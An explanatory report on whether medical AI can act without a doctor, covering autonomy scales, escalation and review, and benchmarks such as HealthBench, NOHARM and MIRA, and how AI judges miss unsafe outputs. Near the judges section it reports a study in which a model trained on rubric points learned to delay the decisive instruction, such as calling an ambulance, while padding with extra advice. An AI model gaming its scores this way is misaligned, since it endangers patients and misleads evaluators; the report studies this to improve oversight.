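# Medical AI that acts without a doctor: measuring readiness, and why permission lags behind ability

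## What it means for a medical AI to act on its own

Medical artificial intelligence is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan, suggesting a diagnosis or choosing a drug. In the 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics using rules people had written by hand. Most of the systems now under debate run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can discuss almost any patient in ordinary language. Developers increasingly build these models into *agents*, programs that plan a series of steps, look things up in the patient's record, call other software and revise their plans as results come in. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trace the development from MYCIN to these agents in *Agentic AI in medicine*, and caution that being able to carry out many steps in a row does not imply unrestricted clinical autonomy.

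An AI agent connected to a hospital's ordering system can send a prescription to a pharmacy, but it may not have permission to. Much of the current argument over medical AI is about this gap between ability and permission.

### The steps of looking after a patient

Researchers have studied diagnosis far more than the reasoning that follows it, called management reasoning. *Management reasoning scripts*, an analysis of simulated consultations, defines this as how a clinician combines findings, medical knowledge, the patient's preferences and the circumstances to decide on treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the use of limited resources. *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education*, a paper on trainee doctors who find such decisions hard, adds monitoring to the list. These five decisions, together with diagnosis and the conversation that precedes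 it, make seven steps.

| Step | What someone decides | What reaches the patient |
|---|---|---|
| History | Which questions to ask, and when to stop asking | Questions |
| Tests | Which blood tests, scans or examinations to order | A needle, a dose of radiation, a bill, a wait |
| Diagnosis | What is wrong, and how sure anyone can be | Nothing, until someone acts on it or tells the patient |
| Treatment | A drug, a procedure, a referral, or none of these | The treatment, or its absence |
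| Dosing | How much, how often, for how long | The amount of drug in the body |
| Monitoring | What to measure to see whether the treatment helps or harms | Repeat tests, and a treatment that continues, changes or stops |
| Follow-up | Who sees the patient next, and when | An appointment, or no further contact |

Tests, treatment, dosing, monitoring and follow-up all end in an action that affects the patient, while history and diagnosis produce information, which does harm only through what somebody does with it. This distinction is less clear when the software talks directly to the patient. A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain that he has heartburn has issued no order, but he may well stay at home because of it. With no clinician in between, the diagnosis has the same effect as a decision not to treat him.

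Management also has fewer fixed answers than diagnosis. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, a paper on how to teach prescribing, points out that a patient's wishes don't affect what disease they have but often affect the choice of treatment, which also depends on what is available and on adjustments over the following weeks. Two good doctors may agree that a patient has high blood pressure and prescribe different drugs for it. This makes management harder to grade than diagnosis, for both human trainees and machines.

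*Autonomous patient management* means that an AI takes the history, orders tests, diagnoses, treats and follows up, with a clinician involved only in exceptional cases. Most proposals for letting AI act alone cover much less, often a single step for a single condition.

### Capability and authority

*Capability* is how well a system performs a clinical task when tested. *Deployment authority* is the legal and institutional permission to carry out a clinical decision on a patient without a clinician approving it first. A hypothetical case shows how large the gap between them can be.

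A man of 58 takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. His readings at home average 152 over 94, which is too high, and the blood tests in his clinic record are normal. A language model with access to that record concludes that the dose should go up to 20 mg, with a blood test two weeks later to check his kidneys and his potassium, which the drug can raise. The clinic could use this model in any of three ways:

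- *Answering.* The man's doctor asks the model what to do next, reads the reply, and writes whatever prescription she thinks right.
- *Drafting.* The model fills in the prescription and the laboratory request and puts both in the doctor's queue. Nothing happens until she signs.
- *Issuing.* The model sends the prescription to the pharmacy and a message to the patient. The doctor may learn of it on Friday, from a list.

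A medical AI has some authority when it issues an order, but none when it only answers a question or drafts an order for a doctor. Only the authority differs between these cases, since the model, any examination score it has earned, the patient's record and the conclusion are all the same.

Now suppose the conclusion is wrong. Last week an urgent-care centre measured the man's potassium at 5.7, well above normal, but the result is in a scanned letter that the model never opened. A higher dose could raise his potassium further, and high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. If the model only answers questions, the doctor must write the order herself and may remember the letter. If it drafts orders, she may still catch the mistake, but is less likely to when she has forty drafts to sign before lunch. If it issues orders, the remaining safeguards are a pharmacist, who probably cannot see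 the letter, and a blood test in a fortnight. How much harm the mistake does depends on the checks between the model and the patient, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. Alon Bergman, a senior fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, made a similar complaint in an interview with Penn LDI about a White House order on government review of powerful AI models. He objected that the review looks at the model, while "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

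Other industries draw the same distinction. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil, where they work, rates its AI agents on two five-step scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. They compare this with employment, where a person may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature. Capability is rated first and limits the permission an agent can receive, so a system fit only to give advice is never allowed to act. Within that limit, permission depends on how much damage an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would answer for it. A very capable system may therefore be closely supervised while a weaker one acts freely within narrow limits. In medicine, for example, software that can only detect diabetic eye disease in a photograph may have an authority that a far more versatile language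 model lacks.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that a better model does not automatically make it more autonomous. They describe how an imaginary agent, given the same model, tools and request, would behave at five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, it helps a user who does the planning. At the highest, it does the work while the user only observes.

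Issuing an order takes skills that answering a question does not, such as finding the scanned letter, noticing that something is missing, matching the right order to the right patient, and stopping when the case is too hard. When a model only answers questions, the doctor supplies these skills, so good answers don't yet establish that the model can issue orders on its own. If a regulator turns down a system with excellent scores, permission may be lagging behind ability, or the scores may come from a narrower task than the one the developer wants the system to take over.

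### Scales of autonomy

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of autonomy for medical agents, adapted from the scales engineers use for self-driving cars and surgical robots. The definitions reflect the survey's focus on agents that work on medical images.

At Level 1, *assisted* autonomy, the agent responds to explicit requests by suggesting findings or filling in a report template, and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, *cooperative* autonomy, the agent breaks a task into parts on its own initiative, calls specialised tools and presents a combined result, which a clinician reviews and can override before anything happens to the patient. At Level 3, *fully autonomous* operation, the agent runs a whole workflow within regulatory limits, from checking image quality through diagnosis to the report and follow-up appointment,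 and a person steps in only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues, whose literature search ran to June 2026, judged that no system had fully reached Level 3, although they counted some automated radiology pipelines as significant steps towards it.

An AI can act without a doctor and still fall short of Level 3, which requires an agent to cover the whole workflow without a clinician approving each decision. In their later phase, Utah's prescribing pilots provide for software that renews one class of prescription and sends the renewals straight to the pharmacist. This software is independent enough for Level 3 but covers far too little of the workflow. It does not fit Level 2 either, since nobody reviews its decisions before they take effect. The scale also mixes ability with permission. An agent moves from Level 1 to Level 2 largely by being able to do more, and from Level 2 to Level 3 largely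 by needing less approval. Zheng and colleagues criticise scales modelled on self-driving cars for the same problem. The blood-pressure model could move most of the way up such a scale without becoming more capable.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) avoids the difficulty by grading one task and its action at a time, within the workflow where the software runs. The five grades are information, advice, execution that a human confirms, delegated action within fixed bounds, and adaptive autonomous management. The most important boundary for this report is between human-confirmed execution and delegated action. Beyond it, the software acts without a clinician authorising each case at the time, and this is where deployment authority begins. A single agent can have different grades for different tasks. For example, it might advise on chemotherapy, draft laboratory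 requests and send vaccination reminders by itself. Liu and Liu also treat greater autonomy as optional, since advice, or a draft that a doctor signs, may remain the right arrangement for some tasks however good the software becomes.

*CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guidance on the wording of billing codes, uses "autonomous" in yet another sense. It classifies AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous for a particular service or procedure, so software can be labeled autonomous without managing anyone's care.

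### Stakes, escalation and review

The *stakes* of a decision are how much harm it can do if it is wrong and how hard that harm is to reverse. An acne cream may irritate the skin, but the irritation is minor and ends when the patient stops using the cream. A blood thinner at twice the right dose can cause a bleed in the brain, which stopping the drug does not undo. The Utah Office of AI Policy, which supervises the state's pilots, uses the same two measures. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office becomes less willing to test an AI as the harm from a wrong answer gets greater and harder to undo.

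The stakes of a decision depend on the patient, so a list of drugs captures them only roughly. Another month of lisinopril is low-stakes for most people who take it but much more serious for a man with a potassium of 5.7. Any system that acts alone therefore needs a way to recognise patients who do not belong in its easy category and pass them to a clinician.

*Escalation* means that the AI hands a case to a physician because a rule, a doubt or a person's request calls for it. A rule might cover pregnancy, a doubt might arise when the patient's account conflicts with the record, or the patient might ask to talk to a human. A *missed escalation* is a case that needed a physician but that the AI handled alone. An *unnecessary escalation* is a case that went to a physician although the AI could have handled it safely. Either error is easy to eliminate if any amount of the other is acceptable.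 For example, a system that escalates every case has no missed escalations, but it doesn't save anyone any work.

Physicians can also check cases that the AI has not escalated. In *prior review*, a physician checks each AI decision before it takes effect. This can stop an error from reaching the patient, but it takes physician time for every case, which limits how many patients the system can treat. In *retrospective review*, a physician checks all or a sample of the decisions after they have taken effect. This takes less physician time and scales better, but by then the patient has already received the treatment. Retrospective review can protect that patient only to the extent that the harm is reversible. Otherwise, it can only help prevent similar errors in later patients.

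An AI has no deployment authority while a physician reviews its decisions before they take effect, even if the physician never changes one. It gains that authority when the review moves to after the decisions take effect. Supervisors often base that move on the *agreement rate*, the share of AI decisions that the reviewing physician endorses. A high agreement rate doesn't show that the decisions are correct, because a physician who missed the same scanned letter as the AI can endorse the same wrong dose. Authority is also different from responsibility, since a physician's name can stay on a prescription that no physician read before it went out.

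### Who grants authority, and on what evidence

Device regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, decide whether a company may market a product for a medical purpose, while licensing bodies decide who may practise medicine. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the American boards have formed a group to study AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. Lawmakers write the statutes that regulators and licensing bodies apply, and can relax or replace them. Hospitals choose which tools to use on their own patients, and may refuse one that every other body allows.

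The American Medical Association holds that agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA* in October. Fan and colleagues rank the available evidence by how close it comes to routine practice. Fixed question sets are furthest away, followed by simulated workflows, records of past patients, testing by outsiders or at other institutions, and finally trials in working clinics. They add that even the top-ranked evidence does not by itself establish that a system is safe.

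Each kind of evidence measures something different. The cheapest to produce is the scored *vignette*, a written description of a test patient. Physicians or an *AI judge* (a model that grades another model's output) mark the model's answer against a *rubric*, a physician-written list of criteria with points. The score can show whether a model can work out what to do once somebody else has collected the facts. Researchers use simulated patients and mock record systems to test whether the model can collect the facts itself and complete a task that takes several steps. Studies with real patients, who forget things and leave things out, can show whether the model still performs well and whether patients fare as well as they would under ordinary care.

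Comparisons of an AI alone with an AI and a physician together test whether the physician's review makes care safer, as most safety arrangements assume. Device trials test whether one product does one defined task accurately enough in the people it is meant for. State-supervised pilots can show how often physicians agree with an AI's prescribing decisions, how often the AI escalates a case, and what goes wrong once it acts without prior review, but only for the low-stakes cases the state allows.

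## Benchmarks that score written answers

Researchers first tested medical language models with multiple-choice questions from licensing examinations, which come with an answer key and take almost no effort to mark. Models soon reached the pass mark for physicians, and the questions were no longer much use for distinguishing good models from better ones. The questions had never closely resembled practice either, since real cases don't come with a list of possible answers. When a doctor asks a model a real question, it replies with several paragraphs, and two good replies may not have a sentence in common. People need a rubric to mark such replies, and they generally use a second model when there are thousands to mark.

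### How a rubric turns a reply into a score

OpenAI released a rubric-based test called HealthBench in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, some with patients and some with clinicians, and the model writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for every conversation and assigned points to each one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, there are about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. They cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and whether the model followed instructions. OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 model grades each reply against the criteria.

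Some criteria carry negative points for content a reply should not contain. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) gives the formula for a later version of the test. A reply's score is the points it earns minus any penalties, divided by the total positive points available. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

Take the man from the hypothetical case earlier, whose blood pressure stays too high on 10 mg of lisinopril. His doctor asks two models what to do next, and a physician has written this rubric for the replies:

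| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises a higher dose of lisinopril, or a second drug | +7 |
| Orders a test of kidney function and potassium in about two weeks | +6 |
| Asks whether he has had blood tests anywhere else recently | +4 |
| Explains which symptoms need urgent care | +3 |
| Recommends a potassium-based salt substitute, which is risky with lisinopril | −9 |

Model A recommends a higher dose, a blood test in two weeks and a list of warning symptoms, which earns 16 points. It loses 9 points for also suggesting the salt substitute. Its score is (16 − 9) ÷ 20, or 35%. Model B recommends only the higher dose and earns 7 points out of 20, which is also 35%.

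Model B's reply is thin, but a doctor would probably order the blood test from habit. Model A's reply looks thorough, so she may well recommend the salt substitute to the patient. Model A's error is more dangerous, but both models score 35%.

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. When OpenAI gave doctors replies from its September 2024 models to edit, the doctors could improve them, but by April 2025, according to The Decoder, o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the doctors did.

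### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free chatbot for verified health professionals in the United States, and published a harder test, HealthBench Professional. The test has 525 tasks, which OpenAI picked from 15,079 conversations with physicians. OpenAI selected them for quality, representativeness and difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. The tasks cover three areas: consultation about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Some tasks are adversarial, meaning the physician deliberately tried to get a bad answer from the model.

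A score of 59 means that the model's replies earned 59% of the available points on a set of mostly hard cases. Some of these cases don't involve managing a patient, so a model could gain several points by getting better at summarising research papers. Because of this selection of cases, the score doesn't mean that 41% of a model's everyday advice is wrong.

The scoring also penalizes length, because a reply that lists twenty possible measures will meet more criteria than one that picks the right three, even if doctors would not want to read it. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses HealthBench Professional as one of several tests, notes that length can influence automated marking and therefore reports the length-adjusted score.

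For comparison, OpenAI had physicians write replies to tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*). Their replies scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which adds a search of clinical sources. In September, OpenAI updated these figures in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its next major model.

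| Published | Who or what wrote the replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Physicians, own specialty, unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| April 2026 | ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4 | 59.0 |
| September 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
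| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |

By September, several general-purpose models had overtaken the specialised product from April, and all those in the table scored well above the physicians. The ranking among the leading models is less certain, because OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and, where Fable 5.1 refused a task, substituted an answer from the weaker Opus 5. This may partly explain why Fable 5.1 scored below the model it replaced.

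OpenAI built both the test and ChatGPT for Clinicians, the product that scored well on it. It also chose the cases, organised the physicians' replies and supplied the judge, GPT-5.4, which is the same model that wrote the product's replies. None of this shows that the result is wrong, but OpenAI has an interest in the result and made many of the choices behind it, and even small choices turn out to affect scores.

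Cruz and Rey-Blanco's own results suggest how much the judge and the test method can change a score. They also have an interest, because they work for TietAI, a company that built a rival system out of Google's Gemini models. Their final version scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as judge and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was wider for an earlier version, which scored 58.5 with GPT-5 and 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may give higher scores to replies from its own family, or it may score all replies more generously. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. They also found that 22% of the tasks contain a follow-up question, and that a common way of running the test passes only the last message to the model. Restoring the earlier messages raised the score by 5 to 6 points without any change to the system. OpenAI hasn't documented which method it used for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Given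 effects of this size, a lead of two or three points means very little, but the fifteen-point gap between the physicians and OpenAI's product is harder to attribute to them.

OpenAI also used human judges in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026). Physicians again wrote replies with unlimited time and web access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, covering 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, above the physicians' replies. It also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and failed less often to ask for information it needed. Using human judges removes the concern about GPT-5.4 grading its own replies, but OpenAI still selected the conversations and recruited both groups of physicians.

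Part of the gap may come from doctors leaving out steps they expect the reader to handle. A specialist who answers a colleague's question in four sentences assumes that the colleague will arrange the routine tests and tell the patient when to come back. Under a rubric, answers earn points only for what is written down. The physicians' score of 43.7 therefore reflects both how completely they write and how well they would treat the patient, and it doesn't show how much each contributes.

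OpenAI does not use any of this to argue that the product should be allowed to act alone. *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI's help page for the product, says that it is meant to support professional judgment and that clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions.

### Counting the dangerous replies

A system can have a good average score and still give some terrible answers. An early version of TietAI's system scored 74.3 on kidney medicine and 24.3 on eye medicine. Severe errors are even harder to spot in an average because there may be only a few of them.

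Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to count them in *First, do NOHARM*. Their cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the record. The researchers selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed enough details that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, they listed things a doctor might plausibly do, about 42 on average, such as ordering a particular test, starting a drug at a given dose or sending the patient to an emergency department.

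Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9. The doctor should take actions rated 7 or more, so leaving one out is an error of *omission*. The doctor should avoid actions rated 3 or less, so recommending one is an error of *commission*. Ratings of 1 and 9 stand for severe harm, and Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters did. An AI judge identifies the actions in a model's reply and matches them to the list.

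The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. Wu and colleagues ran the automated tests in May and June 2026. The advice, if followed exactly as written, could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. The clinical search tools had the lowest rates of potential severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

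For comparison, the researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model was safer, with the potential for severe harm in about two-thirds as many cases. In a linked experiment, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the same cases and, on average, scored below the leading models.

How worrying the omissions are depends on who uses the reply. Wu and colleagues found that their judge was very strict and often scored an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may reasonably leave to the doctor who asked. They suggest that in such cases the mistake would be the clinician's, for treating the reply as a complete plan. That is a fair defence of a model that gives advice, but not of one that issues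 orders, because a laboratory won't run a test that the model only implied. The strict marking is therefore arguably about right for the systems this report covers.

For each case, specialists approved ten changes to the patient's description that would not affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the changed versions. Real records are full of such items, and a system working alone would have to ignore most of them.

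The specialists added missing details to some of the benchmark's cases so that a reader could answer them from the text alone, which probably made them easier for everyone. All the cases are puzzles from outpatient clinics, and they include few emergencies and few of the routine decisions that make up most of primary care. No patient received any of this advice, so the percentages describe what experts think could have happened. The doctors in the linked experiment used GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and the current rates may be lower.

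### Right at the end, wrong at the start

Most written tests present a case all at once, but in a clinic the facts arrive in stages, and a doctor has to decide what to look for before knowing what is wrong. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 staged teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case begins with the patient's story and examination. The model first selects the conditions that could explain them, a list doctors call the *differential diagnosis*. Then it chooses tests, makes a final diagnosis and plans the treatment.

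According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. On the differential diagnosis, the models often failed more than 80% of the time. Their performance on treatment questions fell in between.

The 80% failure rate counts a reply as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Peter Attia, a physician who writes about medical research, has pointed out that accuracy on the differential diagnosis was around 75% with partial credit. The two numbers are compatible. Suppose a question has six options and a model classifies each one correctly 75% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all six right only about 18% of the time (0.75⁶), so it fails 82% of the questions. Such a model makes many mistakes, but its answers still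 contain some information about what might be wrong with the patient.

Rao and colleagues combined the stages into one number, the PrIME-LLM score, which they designed to reward models that do well at every stage. They plot a model's accuracy in five categories (the four stages plus miscellaneous questions) on five evenly spaced axes and join the points into a polygon. The score is the area of that polygon as a share of the area a perfect model would fill. If the five accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅, this works out as

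(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) ÷ 5.

The formula rewards balance less than it seems to. A model with 90% in every category scores 0.81, while a model with the same average but 100% in four categories and 50% in the fifth scores 0.80. The formula mostly squares the accuracy, which spreads the models out without changing their order much. Overall accuracies ran from 0.81 to 0.90 and PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The separate results for each stage are more informative than the combined score.

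The models are also old by now. Rao and colleagues did their analyses between January and December 2025, and the newest systems they tested include GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search to compare the basic models, but a developer building a medical agent would turn both on. They didn't test any doctors, so nobody knows how doctors would score under the same all-or-nothing marking. And since the cases are public, the models may have seen them in training. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet be relied on for unsupervised decisions about patients. That conclusion was reasonable for the models and settings they tested, but it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

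This pattern is still worth checking in newer models because it matters much more for a system that acts. If the system leaves a blood clot in the lung off its list of possible diagnoses, nobody orders the scan that would show it. High accuracy at the final stage then doesn't help, because the test included the scan result in the case.

### When a model does the marking

HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and NOHARM all depend on AI judges. Medical students marked the PrIME-LLM cases by hand. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026), a perspective article led from Johns Hopkins University, collects the evidence on how well AI judges work, and much of it is discouraging.

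Their main example is an AI scribe, a program that writes up the notes of a consultation. A scribe might leave out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain came back. In one experiment they cite, researchers tested whether judges notice such omissions by giving them an intact note and the same note with a fact removed. Across eight designs, the judges could tell the two apart little better than chance, although they were good at spotting added or changed facts. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. Detection improved, though only partly, when the judge checked the note for each fact from the conversation, one at a time.

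Judges can also be far too lenient. In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine, judges agreed reasonably well with physicians when both used a graded safety scale. But when the researchers asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Small changes in the instructions can also change the results substantially. In an audit of three commercial scribes, giving the judge a different instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

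Developers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with physicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example to show why this isn't enough. A judge and a group of clinicians each label 100 notes as safe or unsafe. The judge passes five notes that the clinicians call unsafe and flags five that they call safe, and they agree on the other 90. *Sensitivity* is the share of the unsafe notes that the judge catches.

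| | Unsafe notes are common | Unsafe notes are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the clinicians call unsafe | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes the judge catches | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe notes the judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Safe notes the judge flags | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with the clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

When unsafe notes are rare, the judge misses every one and still agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time. Its agreement would rise to 95% if it simply passed every note. Dangerous replies are likely to be rare in any system good enough for people to consider letting it act alone, so a high agreement rate is least reassuring for those systems.

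OpenAI's main evidence for the original HealthBench judge was that it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, and the constructed example shows how little that can guarantee. The problem with omissions is probably less severe in these benchmarks, because a HealthBench judge gets a list of specific things to look for and doesn't have to work out for itself what is missing. This is close to the method that partly restored detection in the experiment with the notes. NOHARM's judge could likewise report so many omissions because specialists had already written down what belonged in the reply. Wu and colleagues checked that judge against 1,410 labels from three physicians and found slightly closer agreement between judge and physicians than among the physicians (0.804 against 0.784, where 1 is perfect). They also tried judges from other companies, and OpenAI's models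 still came out strongest when Claude and Gemini did the marking, which is some evidence that judges don't simply favour models from their own company. But no judge of this kind can catch a danger that the rubric's writers didn't think of.

A judge becomes less reliable once developers start optimizing for its scores. A team that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one will also tend to keep whatever errors the judge overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a model on the sum of its rubric points. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and to make up the points with additional advice. Its training score rose, but by criteria that physicians had kept aside, its replies were less appropriate than before training. The scoring in the blood-pressure example has the same weakness, because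 enough small merits can offset one dangerous fault.

They recommend measuring the judge's misses and keeping it out of the final decision. Before a test, the team should fix the judge's exact model, prompt and rubric. Several clinicians should mark the same cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The report should give the number of failures the judge missed on each criterion, and clinicians should regularly check a random sample of the replies it passed, because problems it misses won't be referred to them. If a team has used the judge's scores to choose or train a new version of a system, it should compare that version with the old one on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version they are assessing. They also recommend a study in the clinic for broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse.

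Current practice falls far short of this. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, in which 13 studies had no validation by human experts and the others typically used three experts. They also acknowledge weaknesses in their own evidence. Of their 66 references, 19 are preprints, and they describe their requirements as proposals that still need testing. They disclose that one of them, Jeffrey Jopling, co-founded aprentis, a company that develops infrastructure for accountable clinical AI autonomy. The company could benefit if hospitals adopted demanding rules for checking AI. Jopling and a coauthor also helped write studies that the article cites. Readers can check the argument about agreement and sensitivity by hand, whatever the writers' interests, but the estimates of how badly AI judges perform need confirmation from people with less at stake.

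### From a written reply to a managed patient

A poor result on these tests is good evidence against letting a system act without a doctor. A model that recommends the wrong treatment when given the facts is unlikely to do better when it has to find them itself. Written tests are cheap enough to repeat with every new version, so they can screen out systems that aren't worth a clinical study.

Good results support the more limited but fairly secure conclusion that current models usually know what to do once someone else has collected the facts. Several tests with different methods support this, including one judged by physicians, and the best models did better than doctors in the tests that compared them. Most of this evidence counts against the claim that AI can't yet be trusted with patients because it doesn't know enough medicine.

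A HealthBench task ends when the model has written its answer, but managing a patient continues after the reply. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how the model decides whether to change its advice when a blood test comes back, or when the patient stops taking his tablets because they make him cough. A rubric can give points for telling a patient to go to hospital, so it can detect some missed escalations. It can't show how many unnecessary escalations the model would produce in an ordinary week, because the benchmark uses a selection of difficult cases and an ordinary week's cases are mostly easy.

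NOHARM has 100 basic cases, so a system with a severe error rate of 2.9% made severe errors in about three of them. By a standard rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. A future model that made no severe errors on the 100 cases could therefore still have a true rate of about 3%, or 300 patients in every 10,000.

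## Tests on simulated patients and records

In an emergency department, a doctor has to look for most of the facts that a written case supplies. A woman who arrives short of breath may mention last week's long flight only if someone asks about travel. Rao and colleagues' staged cases were closer to this than a single block of text, but each stage supplied its facts regardless of what the model had chosen to do.

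In an interactive test, the model has to ask for information. Ideally, the patient's condition also changes in response to the model's actions, as it would in real treatment. A nosebleed, for example, means something different the day after a patient starts a blood thinner. Researchers build these tests around a simulated patient, played by an actor or a second language model. They often add a *sandboxed* health record, a working copy of hospital software in which orders are never carried out, so even a potentially fatal mistake by an agent harms no one.

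### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, presents MIRA, an agent that Kather's team in Dresden tested on emergency cases. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and works inside a record system that uses FHIR, the standard format in which hospital programs exchange data. The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from one American academic hospital. The team chose 574 patients, each with one of eight conditions: appendicitis (148), an inflamed gallbladder (129), a blood clot in the lung (90), diverticulitis (54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23). The team did not give MIRA this list, so it had to come up with each diagnosis itself.

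In each case, MIRA first questions a *patient agent*, a second language model that answers using only the history in the original record. MIRA can then use tools to request an examination, blood tests, cultures and scans, search a catalogue of procedures, order an operation, prescribe drugs, and admit the patient with a final diagnosis. Together, the tools offer more than 85,000 options. An "examination" retrieves the original doctor's written findings, and a test returns the earliest result on file, or "N/A" if the hospital never did that test. In one example, MIRA takes a history, orders blood tests and a chest CT scan, and diagnoses pneumonia. It then admits the patient, prescribes the drugs the patient was already taking, and adds two antibiotics with doses and instructions.

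Physicians worked through 311 of the same cases on a point-and-click screen, with the same patient agent and tools. The team first recruited six doctors, four of whom were still in specialist training. *Nature*'s referees objected that this group couldn't represent "human physicians". The team then recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years' experience and repeated the comparison, as Kather explains in the replies published with the reviews. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was nearly 88%, against 78% for the physicians.

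Ten points is a large lead over qualified specialists, though the setting may have helped MIRA. The physicians were German and were working with American records and unfamiliar software. One referee complained that the task suited an AI agent better than a human. Kather replied that both sides had identical options and that only MIRA was limited to 20 turns of conversation. That answers the objection about unequal rules, but doctors normally look at the patient, and a typed interview still takes away much of what they are good at.

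The choice of cases matters more. A referee said that the team had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses. Kather replied that they had kept patients with vague complaints and excluded only those whose records lacked essential evidence, 26 of the 600 they reviewed by hand. But the selection also left out patients who came in with one suspected illness and turned out days later to have another. The doctors who screened the records already knew each diagnosis and asked whether the first day's information could support it. Later, an independent physician who saw only that information agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all 90 cases checked. This is evidence that the recorded diagnoses are sound, as Kather argues, but also that the cases were fairly clear. A real emergency department sees many patients who can't be diagnosed from the first day's information.

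### Ordering tests and procedures

MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, while the two groups of physicians requested 28.3% and 34.6%. The team at first presented this as thoroughness, but a referee pointed out that it could equally mean a low threshold for testing, which in a real hospital costs money and turns up harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests. Kather answered that MIRA still ordered fewer blood tests than the hospital had, and the team later showed that the excess applied only to blood tests, not scans. This makes the problem much less serious, because an unneeded blood test does little harm in itself, but some patients will still get a scan to explain a slightly odd result.

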